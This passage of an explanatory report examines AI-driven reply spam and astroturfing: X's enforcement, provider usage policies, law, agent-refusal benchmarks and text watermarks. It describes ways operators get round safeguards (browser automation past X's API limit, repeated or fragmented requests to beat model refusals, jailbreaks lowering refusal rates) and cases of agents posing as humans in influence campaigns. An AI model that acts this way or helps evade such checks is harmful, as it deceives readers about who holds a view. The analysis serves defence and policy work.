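| A reply that ReplyGuyX writes and posts through its customer's browser | Banned, because nobody invited it, X didn't approve it and it bypasses the official API |
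| An answer from the rota app's labelled assistant, after the baker asks it a question | Allowed once, if X has approved the assistant |

X lets one person run up to ten accounts, provided they serve different purposes. The operator in the road-closure example, with 15 accounts in one thread, would break that limit. The operator would also break the ban on using several accounts to inflate support for a view, which applies to as few as two accounts.

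X's penalties start with asking the user to solve a puzzle or provide a phone number. X can also rank an account's replies lower, keep its posts out of search, restrict its features or suspend it. It permanently suspends an account the first time it detects a severe violation, and users can appeal. X holds people responsible for any software they connect to their accounts, so a ReplyGuyX customer can't escape a suspension by blaming the software.

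### The API limit of February 2026

Since February 23, X has also enforced part of these rules in software. Anyone on a self-serve plan can reply through the API only if the original author has mentioned the replying account or quoted one of its posts, according to X's developer documentation. Cubbins reported for the technology site PiunikaWeb that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, described this as closing "the front door".

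Before the change, a program could search for posts about shop opening hours, have a model write a reply to each one, and submit the replies through the API. It can still find the posts and generate replies, but X rejects each reply unless the person who wrote the post mentioned or quoted the program's account.

X can enforce the limit without a detector because it only has to check the original post, so the limit is hard to evade with better writing. But it also stops people who write their own replies and publish them through a tool. Ordinal, which makes software for managing social media accounts, tells customers they can no longer use it to comment on most posts by other people.

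The API limit is also stricter than the written rules. The rules allow a shop to send one automated answer to someone who replies to its post, but the API requires that the person mention or quote the shop. The shop might therefore have permission to answer but no self-serve way to do it.

Companies on the Enterprise plan are exempt, as are apps that X classes as public utilities. X's *Enterprise API* directs applicants to a sales team, which sets a custom price. Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* reports that X suggested Enterprise to customers who need to reply without being mentioned, such as for customer service at scale.

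This advice is hard to reconcile with X's guidelines, which apply to all apps and forbid automated support accounts from approaching people who complained publicly but didn't contact the company. An Enterprise customer can get past the technical block and still break the rule. Small spammers probably won't seek Enterprise access, because they would have to negotiate with a salesperson first, but an agency with paying clients might.

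Two accounts with the same operator could also mention each other and then hold an automated conversation through the ordinary API. X bans this kind of coordination, but the limit itself doesn't prevent it.

The largest gap is automation outside the API. Cubbins expected that the "reply guy" strategy would no longer work for people who didn't type their own replies, but software can still open X in a browser, type into the reply box and press the button. ReplyGuyX did this in its June 2026 version, four months after the limit began.

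X threatens permanent suspension for browser automation. Social Media Today quotes Bier's February warning that if "a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the owner was only experimenting. This rule is harder to enforce than the API limit because an automated reply from the customer's own browser comes from the same device and login as the replies the customer types. X has to infer automation from speed, repetition or some other pattern.

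X has since restricted quote-posting through the API to Enterprise customers too. Otherwise, a bot that could no longer reply to the baker could quote the baker's post and add the same remark above it.

### Removing accounts

X has announced several very large removals, which are difficult to compare.

| Date | What X announced |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | It had removed 1.7 million bots engaged in reply spam |
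| April 9, 2026 | It was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute |
| July 24, 2026 | It had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies |
| August 2026 | It had identified about 200,000 accounts in a Chinese bot farm |

Social Media Today reports the first two figures. At April's rate, X would suspend about 300,000 accounts a day, or 42,000 in less than three and a half hours. The July removal may still have improved reply sections more, because the April campaign also covered fake and inactive accounts that might never have replied to anyone.

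The reported dates of bot removals are also unreliable. Ngugi (2026) reports in *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* that X has removed more than 1.7 million bots since January 2026, although X had already announced a removal of the same size in October 2025. X may have removed another 1.7 million, but it seems more likely that the article misdated the earlier removal.

The July campaign is the most relevant because X said it targeted automated replies specifically. According to Montti, Bier said most of the accounts were posting banal commentary about artificial intelligence to attract paid promotion offers from AI companies. Bier also said that 99.99% of spam on X is economically motivated. That number is hard to take literally. For it to be right, X would need two billion spam accounts if all 200,000 Chinese accounts counted as political spam, or two million if only the 200 that posted about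 data centres did.

Bier also described a spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about once every four and a half days. He said X now took 12 to 18 hours to respond to a new method, whereas spam had lasted for months under the old Twitter. If the spammer started each method as soon as it was ready and X always responded that quickly, the spam would have got through only 11–17% of the time. A platform can thus make spamming less profitable without stopping the spammer.

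X published neither its method for finding the 42,000 accounts nor an error rate. If 5% of the removals were mistakes, X wrongly removed 2,100 accounts. At least one person in the campaign got a spam notice by mistake, asked for a review and had the account back about 12 hours later. It is unclear how many others X wrongly removed or how many of them appealed.

Earlier campaigns also suspended real people. Developments Today's *X is suspending bots at scale*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, describes secondary accounts run by humans that X suspended in April. Some owners used them to follow or bookmark adult content privately. Such accounts may post little and have few ties to their owners' public identities, so they can look like unused bots.

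In May, X users reported an error that blocked them for supposedly automated or malicious activity. One user thought it was affecting very active accounts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). X was then introducing measures against AI reply spam that Bier called "Iron Slopdome". The timing suggests a connection, but the error could have had another cause.

### Hiding replies as probable spam

X can also hide an account's replies without taking action against the account. Under one post by Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, X classed 34 of 59 replies as possible spam and hid them. Ngugi reports that Bier, who had left his job by then, looked into it and said 95% of those replies came from language-model bots.

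This is one of the few cases where outsiders can estimate an error rate, if they accept Bier's figure. It implies that about 32 of the hidden replies came from bots and two from people. The other 25 replies stayed visible. If people wrote all 25, X hid two of the 27 human replies, or about 7%. The rate is higher if bots wrote some of the visible replies.

One post is a tiny sample, and posts by famous people attract more bots than usual. A 7% false-positive rate would be much too high on an ordinary thread. If 20 of 1,000 replies were automated, X would hide about 69 replies written by people, more than three times the number of bot replies.

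Hiding a reply does less harm than banning the person who wrote it. It also directly reduces the distortion of apparent opinion, because readers who look only at visible replies won't count the hidden ones. But a person may appeal a suspension within hours and never notice that X hid a reply.

### Asking for a living person

In October 2026 X introduced a check for suspected bot accounts that verifies a person is present. The account holder has to submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition systems (Hutchinson, 2026, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*). X also plans to accept a hand wave in front of the camera.

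Liveness checks test whether a living person, rather than a photograph or recording, is physically in front of the sensor (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining liveness detection*). They give wrongly flagged people a quick way to show that they are real, which they don't have when a text detector flags them. Someone who writes stiff prose and replies to a lot of strangers can pass in a minute.

But a person can pass the check and then switch the reply software back on. A ReplyGuyX customer is a real person with a real account, so they would correctly pass the check, and their replies would still be automated.

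The check also costs little to pass. At the $15 an hour assumed earlier, a one-minute check costs an operator 25 cents in labour, so someone running 15 accounts would spend $3.75. Someone running 200,000 accounts would spend about 3,300 hours and $50,000, which is a real obstacle, especially if X repeats the checks.

The check's effectiveness depends largely on whether X can detect one person passing it for many accounts. A selfie video might make this possible, but with Face ID or Touch ID, an app receives only confirmation that the scan matched someone enrolled on that device. Proving that each account belongs to a different person requires something more, such as a personhood credential. People with good reasons to stay anonymous may also refuse to send X a video of their face, and X could then mistake their accounts for bots.

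### LinkedIn and Reddit

On LinkedIn, by contrast, many machine-written comments probably come from real people using their own names. In May 2026, LinkedIn announced measures to discourage AI content in the name of "keeping conversations real". 404 Media reports that LinkedIn's post button also no longer includes the AI writing assistant.

Removing the button makes AI writing slightly less convenient, but anyone can still paste in text from a chatbot. GPTZero flagged 42% of the LinkedIn items its users scanned between July and October, after the change. There is no comparable figure from before May, so it is unclear whether the share rose or fell.

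Focusing on generic content makes some sense on LinkedIn. A rule against all AI assistance would penalize people who use it to write in a second language, while a rule against automation would miss someone who pastes in fifty empty compliments by hand. But "generic" is a judgement about quality, and LinkedIn users were posting identical congratulations long before ChatGPT.

Each Reddit community has volunteer moderators, whom 404 Media describes as overwhelmingly opposed to AI content. They can apply local rules that would be too strict for a whole platform, such as r/changemyview's ban on AI-generated comments. In mid-2026, Reddit also published a post about spam and bots and ran an advertising campaign called "people are best".

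The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview was an unusual test of Reddit's enforcement, because the researchers later revealed which accounts were theirs. Reddit had caught several of them on its own, but others kept debating people for months. A typical promotional bot would probably be easier to catch, because nobody checks its replies.

### Platforms that sell automation

LinkedIn offered AI writing tools for years before it began to discourage AI content. X bans unapproved reply bots but offers brands an interface for building their own response agents. Hutchinson suggests that X's launch of Grok-powered bot accounts may have made its bot problem worse. Some spammers have used Grok to generate their replies, and Bier said in July that X had just blocked one way of doing this.

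X also relies on automated writing for Community Notes, the corrections and added context that appear under misleading posts. Since July 2025, X has let contributors write and submit notes automatically. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes readers could see in the first three weeks of May 2026. X's developer rules make a similar exception for its own products, banning the use of X's data to train any AI model except Grok.

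The platforms respond that some uses of AI help users and others don't. X says approved reply bots can provide timely assistance. Bier objected in July to software engaging with people "without a human in the loop". In February he said X wanted to support legitimate agents but needed time to do it properly. LinkedIn told 404 Media that AI can help people start writing, but that it focuses on conversations that advance their careers.

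X's distinction is reasonable, though limited. Someone who asks a shop's labelled bot about opening hours wants an answer and knows a bot is giving it, whereas the baker didn't ask for a fake anecdote about a rota app. Community Notes are easier to defend than hidden reply bots because other contributors rate a note before readers see it.

This arrangement is weak because X both decides who qualifies and sells the service. Neither its guidelines nor its automation rules provide for anyone outside X to review approvals, and the companies best able to get around the API limit are those that pay for Enterprise access. "Without a human in the loop" is also a poor guide to what X permits, since an approved automated shop assistant can answer customers with nobody checking each reply, and is acceptable because customers asked for it.

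Subscription income is a less convincing explanation for X's inconsistency. Even if all 42,000 accounts had paid $8 a month for Premium, X would have lost only about $336,000 a month by removing them. It could easily lose more if spam drove away advertisers or ordinary subscribers.

### What outsiders can check

The API limit has the clearest direct effect, because X now rejects replies it used to accept. It is unclear how many spammers moved to browsers and how many gave up. The 42,000 accounts X found five months later show that the limit didn't end automated replies, but without it there might have been many more.

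Ngugi reports that generic replies posted for cryptocurrency rewards dropped sharply after the July removals, but gives no numbers. In January, X had already banned apps that paid for posts, so it is hard to attribute the drop to the July removals alone. A user quoted by The News International still saw so many automated replies that there seemed to be "millions more left", though this was also an impression rather than a measurement.

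In April, Bier said no existing technology could fix reply spam aimed at cryptocurrency accounts, according to *80% of Crypto Is Bots* (Okoth, 2026). By July he was promising users a better feed within 6 to 12 hours. Both statements could be true, since X can stop one attack without having a general solution.

Researchers could test some of these measures without X's help. They could run a decoy account like Akhtar and colleagues', post the same bait before and after a crackdown, and see whether the number of replies fell. They would need several crackdowns or some comparison accounts, because spammers also come and go for reasons unrelated to crackdowns. GPTZero could check its scan results for a sudden change around late July, but it would first have to separate replies from posts.

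X's terms make larger studies difficult. X bans scraping, limits how many posts researchers can share and prohibits using its API to measure its performance against competitors. A cautious university lawyer could apply that last rule to a comparison of reply spam on X and Bluesky, though it may be meant for commercial rivals. X does have special provisions for non-commercial research under the European Union's Digital Services Act.

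Researchers also can't tell from public posts which signals led X to remove an account, how many owners appealed or how many operators came back under new names. Twitter used to share more. On October 26, 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave a group of outside researchers the posts from six networks it had removed, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that outside evidence sometimes supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't. Some networks with alarming numbers of accounts had reached almost nobody.

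X could do the same with the 42,000 accounts, or with a random sample of a few hundred. Researchers could then check how many had posted like bots, how many looked like people and how many readers their replies had reached. To estimate how many bots X missed, they would also need a sample of accounts that it examined and left alone.

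## What agent developers should refuse to build

X can act on an automated reply only after someone submits it. The language model's provider and the tool builder can both act earlier. A tool builder connects the model to social media accounts and offers the result to customers, as BlockAI does with ReplyGuyX. The model can also decline to write the reply. Providers already prohibit most of the harmful uses, but a prohibition helps only if someone can detect violations.

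### What the providers prohibit

Five current policies cover most of the well-known American models. They are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and the acceptable use policy (2026) of SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, which makes Grok. All five ban spam and some form of impersonation, but they differ more on fake engagement and politics.

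| Provider | Fake engagement | Hiding the use of AI | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | General bans on spam and deceit | General ban on deceit | Bans campaigning, lobbying and election interference |
| Anthropic | Bans astroturfing, fake reviews and sockpuppets (invented people run by someone else) | Bans bots that claim to be human | Bans deceptive campaigns and hidden sponsors |
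| Google | General bans on spam and deception | Bans claims that only a human wrote a text, if meant to deceive | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive |
| Meta | Bans fake reviews and other false engagement | Bans presenting output as human-generated | General ban on disinformation |
| SpaceXSI | Bans fake accounts and false endorsements | Bans not being transparent about AI use | General ban on misleading others |

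Meta's clause on human-generated text is oddly broad. Read literally, it might cover a baker who tidies a sentence with Llama and posts it without saying so. Google avoids this by requiring an intention to deceive.

Anthropic's policy is the most detailed. The current version took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas' change tracker, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The policy bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", which is close to a definition of false perceived consensus. It also bans seeding the sources that AI systems search with material that only looks independent, such as a planted forum recommendation for a rota app. Customers may not build or sell tools for either purpose. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds that agents may not produce artificial engagement through likes or comments.

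Anthropic's rules also ban getting around other platforms' terms. X's *Developer Agreement* forbids automation outside the official API, so a tool that posts to X through a browser would break Anthropic's rules if it ran on Claude, even if every reply were true.

OpenAI is stricter about politics. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers comments. It also covers messages tailored to particular groups, even if a human reviews each one before sending it. OpenAI still lets people use its models to draft a speech that a person will give. It says the limits give the public more time to adapt to AI.

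Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content. Its June 2024 policy banned promoting any candidate, party, issue or position. *Usage Policy Update* (2025) replaced this with a ban on deceptive political uses, because the old rule blocked legitimate political writing. A volunteer who uses a model to write 50 honest, signed comments for a mayoral candidate would break OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's.

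OpenAI once controlled the tools more closely. In February 2021 it clarified that developers could not build tweet generators, and it required them to register their applications. It dropped registration in November 2022, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, and relied on monitoring instead. OpenAI now requires prior approval from companies that resell direct access to its models, but not from applications that use a model to power a feature. A new reply tool can therefore have paying customers before anyone at OpenAI has looked at it.

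### What the law requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in effect since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the operator also intends to deceive the person about the content in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. An operator who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

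California's bot law requires a lot of proof, and the lawyer Richard Schwartz (2019) noted "a number of significant limitations" in it. One limitation is the definition of a bot. LegiList's *AB 410* (2025) defines a bot as an automated account whose posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. A founder who clicks "approve" on forty promotional drafts might fall outside that definition. The law also gives individuals no right to sue, although they may try to use California's unfair competition law instead (Mondaq, *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots*).

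The 15 fake residents supporting a road closure probably wouldn't be covered either, unless the town was holding a referendum, because they are trying to influence a council rather than a vote in an election.

In 2025 California considered a broader bill that would have required a bot to disclose that it was a bot before interacting with anyone, and to answer truthfully if asked what it was (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410 (Wilson)*, 2025). A committee held the bill in August 2025, which is the last action recorded (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

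The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, is more useful against product promotion. It prohibits businesses from creating or selling testimonials from customers who don't exist or never used the product. It also prohibits buying or selling fake indicators of social media influence, which include comments as well as followers and likes, if they misrepresent someone's importance for a commercial purpose. The Commission has to show only that the buyer or seller knew or should have known these indicators were fake, which is easier than proving the double intent California requires. The ban on fake testimonials fits the invented café owner who recommends a rota app well, but it doesn't fit the fake residents because they aren't selling anything.

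Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader because it applies whether or not a sale or an election is involved. Since August 2, 2026, companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The July 2026 amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave providers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks, but it kept the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

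Article 50 would require an agent that argued with European residents about the road to disclose that it is AI. It doesn't cover how many people are behind the accounts, so fifteen properly labelled bots could still belong to one person.

### Whether models refuse

Providers try to train their models to follow these policies. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), many developers say this is one purpose of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely.

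Early agents often failed to refuse malicious tasks. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 such tasks, which required several steps with simulated tools and covered 11 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and disinformation. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of them, GPT-4o about half and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%. A standard jailbreak (text meant to make a model ignore its safety training) lowered the refusal rates of GPT-4o and Claude to roughly 14% and 17%.

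*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on working websites, including a Reddit-style forum. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of 250 harmful tasks, and the open model Qwen-2-VL completed 27.3%. These rates understate how often the agents attempted harmful tasks, because an agent can attempt a task and fail.

Newer models do much better on openly harmful requests. *An update on our election safeguards* reports that Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. Because half the requests were legitimate, a model that refused everything would have scored only 50%. The finished version of Mythos Preview also refused to run influence campaigns.

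These results are hard to reconcile with the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic keep finding on their services. Some of those operators used older models, but test prompts also usually contain evidence of harm that a real operator has good reason to leave out. For example, High Five's operator could ask for comments on Philippine politics without mentioning the accounts that would post them.

### Why refusing single requests is weak

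Suppose someone asks a model for a friendly reply supporting a road closure, and it writes, "I'd give up the shortcut for a quieter street. My kids could actually cycle to school." This reply is harmless if the person who posts it has children and holds that opinion. The same words are deceptive if the operator invented the parent, and more so if the operator also invented a pensioner and a shopkeeper who agree.

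A model can't compare requests if the operator makes each one in a new session. If asked whether the children are real, a dishonest operator would say yes, much as the r/changemyview researchers falsely told a model that users had consented.

A high refusal rate also protects less than it seems to. If a model refuses a disguised request with probability r, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

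chance of success = 1 − rᵏ

If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, an operator has about a 10% chance of getting it through at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but operators learn from each refusal, which probably improves their chances. Once a persona prompt gets through, the operator can reuse it to produce thousands of replies. But an operator who succeeds on the 100th attempt leaves the provider with a record of 99 refusals from one customer, which is a much better reason to investigate than anything in the successful request.

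Making the model refuse more readily doesn't solve this. If 20 of 1,000 people who want help with a reply are running fake accounts, refusing everyone stops those 20 and turns away 980 others.

The evidence that would separate the two groups is mostly outside the conversation.

| Fact | The model | The tool builder | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the instructions ask for | Sees it | Sees it | Sees it while it keeps the data |
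| Whether the persona is invented | Only if the prompt gives it away | Often, if customers create personas in the tool | Sometimes, by comparing prompts |
| How many accounts the customer runs | Usually can't tell | Sees every account connected to the tool | Can only infer it |
| Whether a person approves each reply | Usually can't tell | Knows | Usually can't tell |
| Whether the account has a label | Usually can't tell | Knows, if the tool sets it | Usually can't tell |
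| Whether one campaign uses several tools | Can't tell | Can't tell | Sometimes, if the tools use its models |

Providers keep some of the necessary records. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the company keeps prompts, context and outputs sent through its API for 55 days, and authorised employees may read what its systems flag. Several weeks of prompts could reveal a customer writing under contradictory identities, such as a parent and a childless pensioner. Meta also processes customers' content to detect violations, according to the August 2026 terms for its model API reproduced by ConductAtlas. Those terms make developers responsible for actions taken through their products as well as for the text.

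Outsiders can't easily judge how well this monitoring catches reply networks. In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. That total covers every kind of violation, including using Claude from an unsupported country, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate number for fake engagement.

The company that builds a tool usually has the best view of what an ordinary customer does with it, but sometimes the builder is complicit. The company that sold the Malaysian persona platform, for example, was unlikely to report its own clients. In such cases, a model's best chance to refuse may come when it is asked to write the software. A marketing agency might normally ask for a tool that schedules posts for several accounts, but a database that gives each account an invented childhood, a warm-up period and a way to hide its connection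 to the others is much harder to explain. A careful developer can split that work into innocent-looking pieces, but a coding agent often has access to the whole project and can see how they fit together.

### Five requests and who could refuse them

Nobody should refuse to help a baker who drafts a reply about closing on Mondays, writes "we did this last yr", and asks for a tidier version. The prompt shows that the advice came from the user, and the tool builder can see that a person is operating the tool. Neither the model nor the builder can check whether the bakery really closed on Mondays, but the baker is responsible for that claim, just as if they had used a spelling checker.

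The rota app's labelled support assistant is also acceptable as long as it answers only people who have asked it something. The tool builder controls the label and what triggers a reply, so the builder should refuse if a customer wants to turn the label off. Anthropic requires a disclosure at the start of each session or in the product's interface. Readers may enter a public thread partway through and miss a disclosure at the start, so the label should appear beside the account's name on every reply. The model itself can refuse to say yes when someone asks whether they are talking to a person, regardless of its instructions.

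Unsolicited promotion is a harder case. The founder of the rota app may truthfully answer the baker's post with "We ended up building a little app for this." If the founder reads the post and signs the reply, it is ordinary marketing, though perhaps annoying. The same sentence becomes spam when software searches for everyone who mentions staffing and replies to them without human review. The model's prompt includes the instruction to mention the product, but it may not show that nobody will read the reply before it is posted. The tool's developer knows both facts and should refuse to build a tool that combines product promotion with unattended posting. A provider can look for customers who send thousands of requests to promote the same product in replies to unrelated strangers.

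If the prompt also tells the model to invent eight years of running a café, the model has enough evidence to refuse on its own. It can offer to write the reply as the app's maker instead. The operator would lose some sales, but only those that depended on the lie.

A developer can easily see when one operator runs several personas, while the model has little information about it. Fifteen accounts alone prove little, since an agency may manage 15 real shops, but 15 invented people answering the same post mislead readers. A tool could prevent this without analysing the replies, by blocking two accounts from one customer from answering the same post unless both openly show who runs them.

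This check would take little work to add, and honest agencies would rarely notice it. The operator could try to avoid it by buying 15 separate subscriptions, but that would leave records of 15 payments and probably some shared devices or addresses. The provider might also notice 15 customers sending it the same post within an hour. A determined operator could still hide all of that and avoid the check.

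In the last request, an agency wants 200 comments from "ordinary citizens" praising a politician who is paying for them. A model may be able to refuse based on the brief alone, because it states the false identities and the purpose. If the agency leaves out the brief and asks for one comment at a time, the provider may have to infer the purpose from the agency's other work, such as sales pitches like the ones High Five's operator wrote with ChatGPT. The tool builder can ask who the client is and refuse to post political messages that don't name the client. OpenAI's rules would prohibit the 200 comments even if they named the sponsor, while Anthropic's rules depend more on whether the comments are deceptive.

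Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies alone whether a government that asked for an influence campaign would get the same refusal as an agency. Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with some governments, and OpenAI may give approved partners exceptions. Neither policy explicitly excludes influence campaigns from these exceptions.

### Open models, disabled writers and anonymous speech

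An operator whom every provider refuses can download a model. Meta offers Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 408 gigabytes of memory, so most operators would have to rent a server. But a smaller model can write a reply praising a bakery. The network described in *Digital Yard Signs* switched to an uncensored model in 2024 and posted more afterwards. Meta's ban on false engagement also covers downloaded copies of Llama, but Meta can't see what they write.

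Refusal wouldn't make the replies much more expensive either. In the earlier estimate, 1,000 replies cost $9, of which the model accounted for $1, so a model five times as expensive would raise the total to only $13.

This is a good argument against relying on models to refuse, but a weaker one against developers refusing at all. Many operators buy a finished tool because they can't or won't build one, so a tool builder's refusal affects them whichever model the tool uses. The strongest agents, which can keep up long conversations with little supervision, also tend to be hosted by their providers. An operator who has to use something else may get a worse agent, at least for a few months.

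A less obvious drawback of refusal is that a provider's investigators can no longer read an operator's prompts once the operator moves to another model. A provider could reasonably watch the operator's network briefly to learn which accounts belong to it before banning the operator. It would be much harder to justify letting the network deceive people for months because investigators found the prompts interesting.

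Strict refusals would also burden people who have good reasons to write with AI. Someone who types with difficulty may want an agent to draft a reply, open the browser and press the button. Someone writing in a second language may want every sentence rewritten. X's ban on browser automation would work badly for the disabled user, who may be unable to tap the screen. A better test for tool builders is whether the person decided to send this reply to this recipient, and a spoken "yes, post that" is enough to meet it. OpenAI's campaign rules partly accommodate these users by allowing accessibility work, but they ban tailored messages even after human review.

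Anonymous political speech is valuable, which is a serious objection to any rule that requires real names. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets. People who criticise an employer or a government may need a false name and may also want a model to disguise their writing style. A provider that demanded proof of identity before helping with a political comment would endanger some of the people with the most important things to say.

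Protecting pseudonymous speech doesn't require letting one person pose as many. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published *The Federalist Papers* under the single name "Publius", so readers who counted names would have underestimated the number of authors. Astroturfing makes readers overestimate how many people hold a view. A developer can allow each person one pseudonym and still refuse to build agents that post as several people, although it is difficult to tell, without collecting identities, whether one person runs several accounts when the accounts use different tools.

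A sympathetic cause isn't enough to justify building these agents either. The MEK-linked operators opposed a government that persecutes its critics, so some secrecy was understandable. But they had Claude talk to people, apparently without telling them that it was an AI, and those people had at least as much reason to care who was writing.

### A short list of refusals

The law doesn't require everything on this list, and the choice of items is a judgement. Agent developers should refuse to build or run:

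- A system that presents one operator as several independent people. The tool builder should block linked accounts from answering the same post unless they disclose the connection.
- Unattended promotional or political replies to people who didn't ask for them. The tool builder can require an invitation or a person's decision to send each reply.
- An agent that claims to be human, or an unattended account whose owner can remove its AI label. The model can refuse the claim, and the tool builder can fix the label in place.
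- Invented customers and invented first-hand experience offered as real. The model should refuse when the prompt shows the invention, and the builder shouldn't offer fields for creating it.
- Political messages that hide a paying client. The builder should ask who is paying, and the provider should investigate customers whose other work suggests an undisclosed campaign.

The rule against unattended replies is the easiest to dispute, because some of those replies would be useful. A bot might see someone ask which trains are running and be able to answer immediately. But people can mention a labelled bot when they want one, and a small delay seems acceptable if it stops every company that sells a rota app from replying to every post about staffing. The rule also covers only promotion and politics, so the Stealth Mountain bot could keep correcting "sneak peak" on Bluesky.

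## Checking where a reply came from at scale

Platforms will struggle to enforce a rule that a person must decide to send each reply if nobody can check whether a person did. Style detectors make too many mistakes to settle individual cases. Platforms could instead ask for provenance, which is checkable information about what produced a reply and who is responsible for it. That information could support four separate claims.

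| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model wrote the text | A watermark, or the provider's own records | Whether a person chose to post it |
| Particular software posted the reply | A signed request | Whether the software's owner is honest |
| A distinct person holds the account | A personhood credential | Who or what writes the replies |
| A person approved this reply | A confirmation signed on the person's device | Whether the person read it properly |

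A verified person can still paste in text from a chatbot all day, so proof that a human holds an account doesn't show that the human wrote its replies, though people often confuse the two.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider puts into generated text to recognise it later. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one version. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strict version, the model may use only green tokens, which damages the text when only one word will do, since "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". A softer version adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, which has a large effect when several words would fit and almost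 none when only one would.

Anyone who knows the seeding rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. If a person wrote the text, each token has a chance γ of being green, where γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary. For a text of T tokens, g of them green, the test is:

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here z is how many standard deviations the count lies above what chance predicts. With γ = 0.5, a 40-token reply with 28 green tokens has a z of about 2.5. A platform that flagged every reply scoring at least that high would wrongly flag about 570,000 of 100 million human replies. A 200-token reply with 140 green tokens has the same 70% green share, but its z is about 5.7, and a cut-off there would wrongly flag about one of the 100 million.

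Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a cut-off of 4, which would wrongly flag about 3,000 of the 100 million. With the softer watermark, they detected 98.4% of 200-token passages, which averaged about 160 green tokens each. If each token in a shorter reply also had an 80% chance of being green, independently of the others, the same cut-off would catch about 44% of 40-token replies and 7% of 20-token ones, such as the machine-written replies to the baker.

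A smaller green list gives more evidence per token, because a person is less likely to use green tokens by accident. In one example with γ = 0.25, a 36-token passage has 28 green tokens when nine would be expected by chance, a result that is extremely unlikely to be accidental. But this works only if the model has many plausible words to choose from. A reply like "Congratulations, well deserved" has too few alternatives for a detectable pattern to form.

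A platform could also pool the tokens from several replies by one account. Ten 20-token replies with 160 green tokens in total have a z of about 8.5. This should work better than averaging style scores, because someone who writes stiffly has no tendency to pick green tokens. The platform would have to count repeated phrases only once, since the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour.

### SynthID-Text and the watermarks now in use

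According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. When either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, a model normally uses a random number to choose. SynthID-Text replaces that number with one computed from a secret key and the few words that came before, rather than favouring a list of words.

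In Google's design, the model draws a set of candidate tokens according to its usual probabilities. A knockout tournament then selects one of them, with scores computed from the key deciding each match. A detector with the key recalculates the scores and tests whether the chosen tokens score higher than expected by chance. Google served watermarked text to some Gemini users and found no significant difference between its ratings and those of unwatermarked text.

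The think tank CEPA reports that Google uses SynthID in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models that watermark their text, and the watermark applies worldwide. For six older models, an operator might be able to make the watermark unreliable by changing one of the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October. It planned to turn the watermark on for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union within weeks, and to let API customers anywhere opt in. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. It caught substantially fewer passages on mathematics, where there are fewer suitable words to choose from. OpenAI aimed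 for a false-positive rate of 1%, which is too high for checking a whole platform, and a stricter threshold would miss more watermarked text.

OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Anthropic had published no error rates for Claude's watermark by mid-August, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Rewriting, forgery and open models

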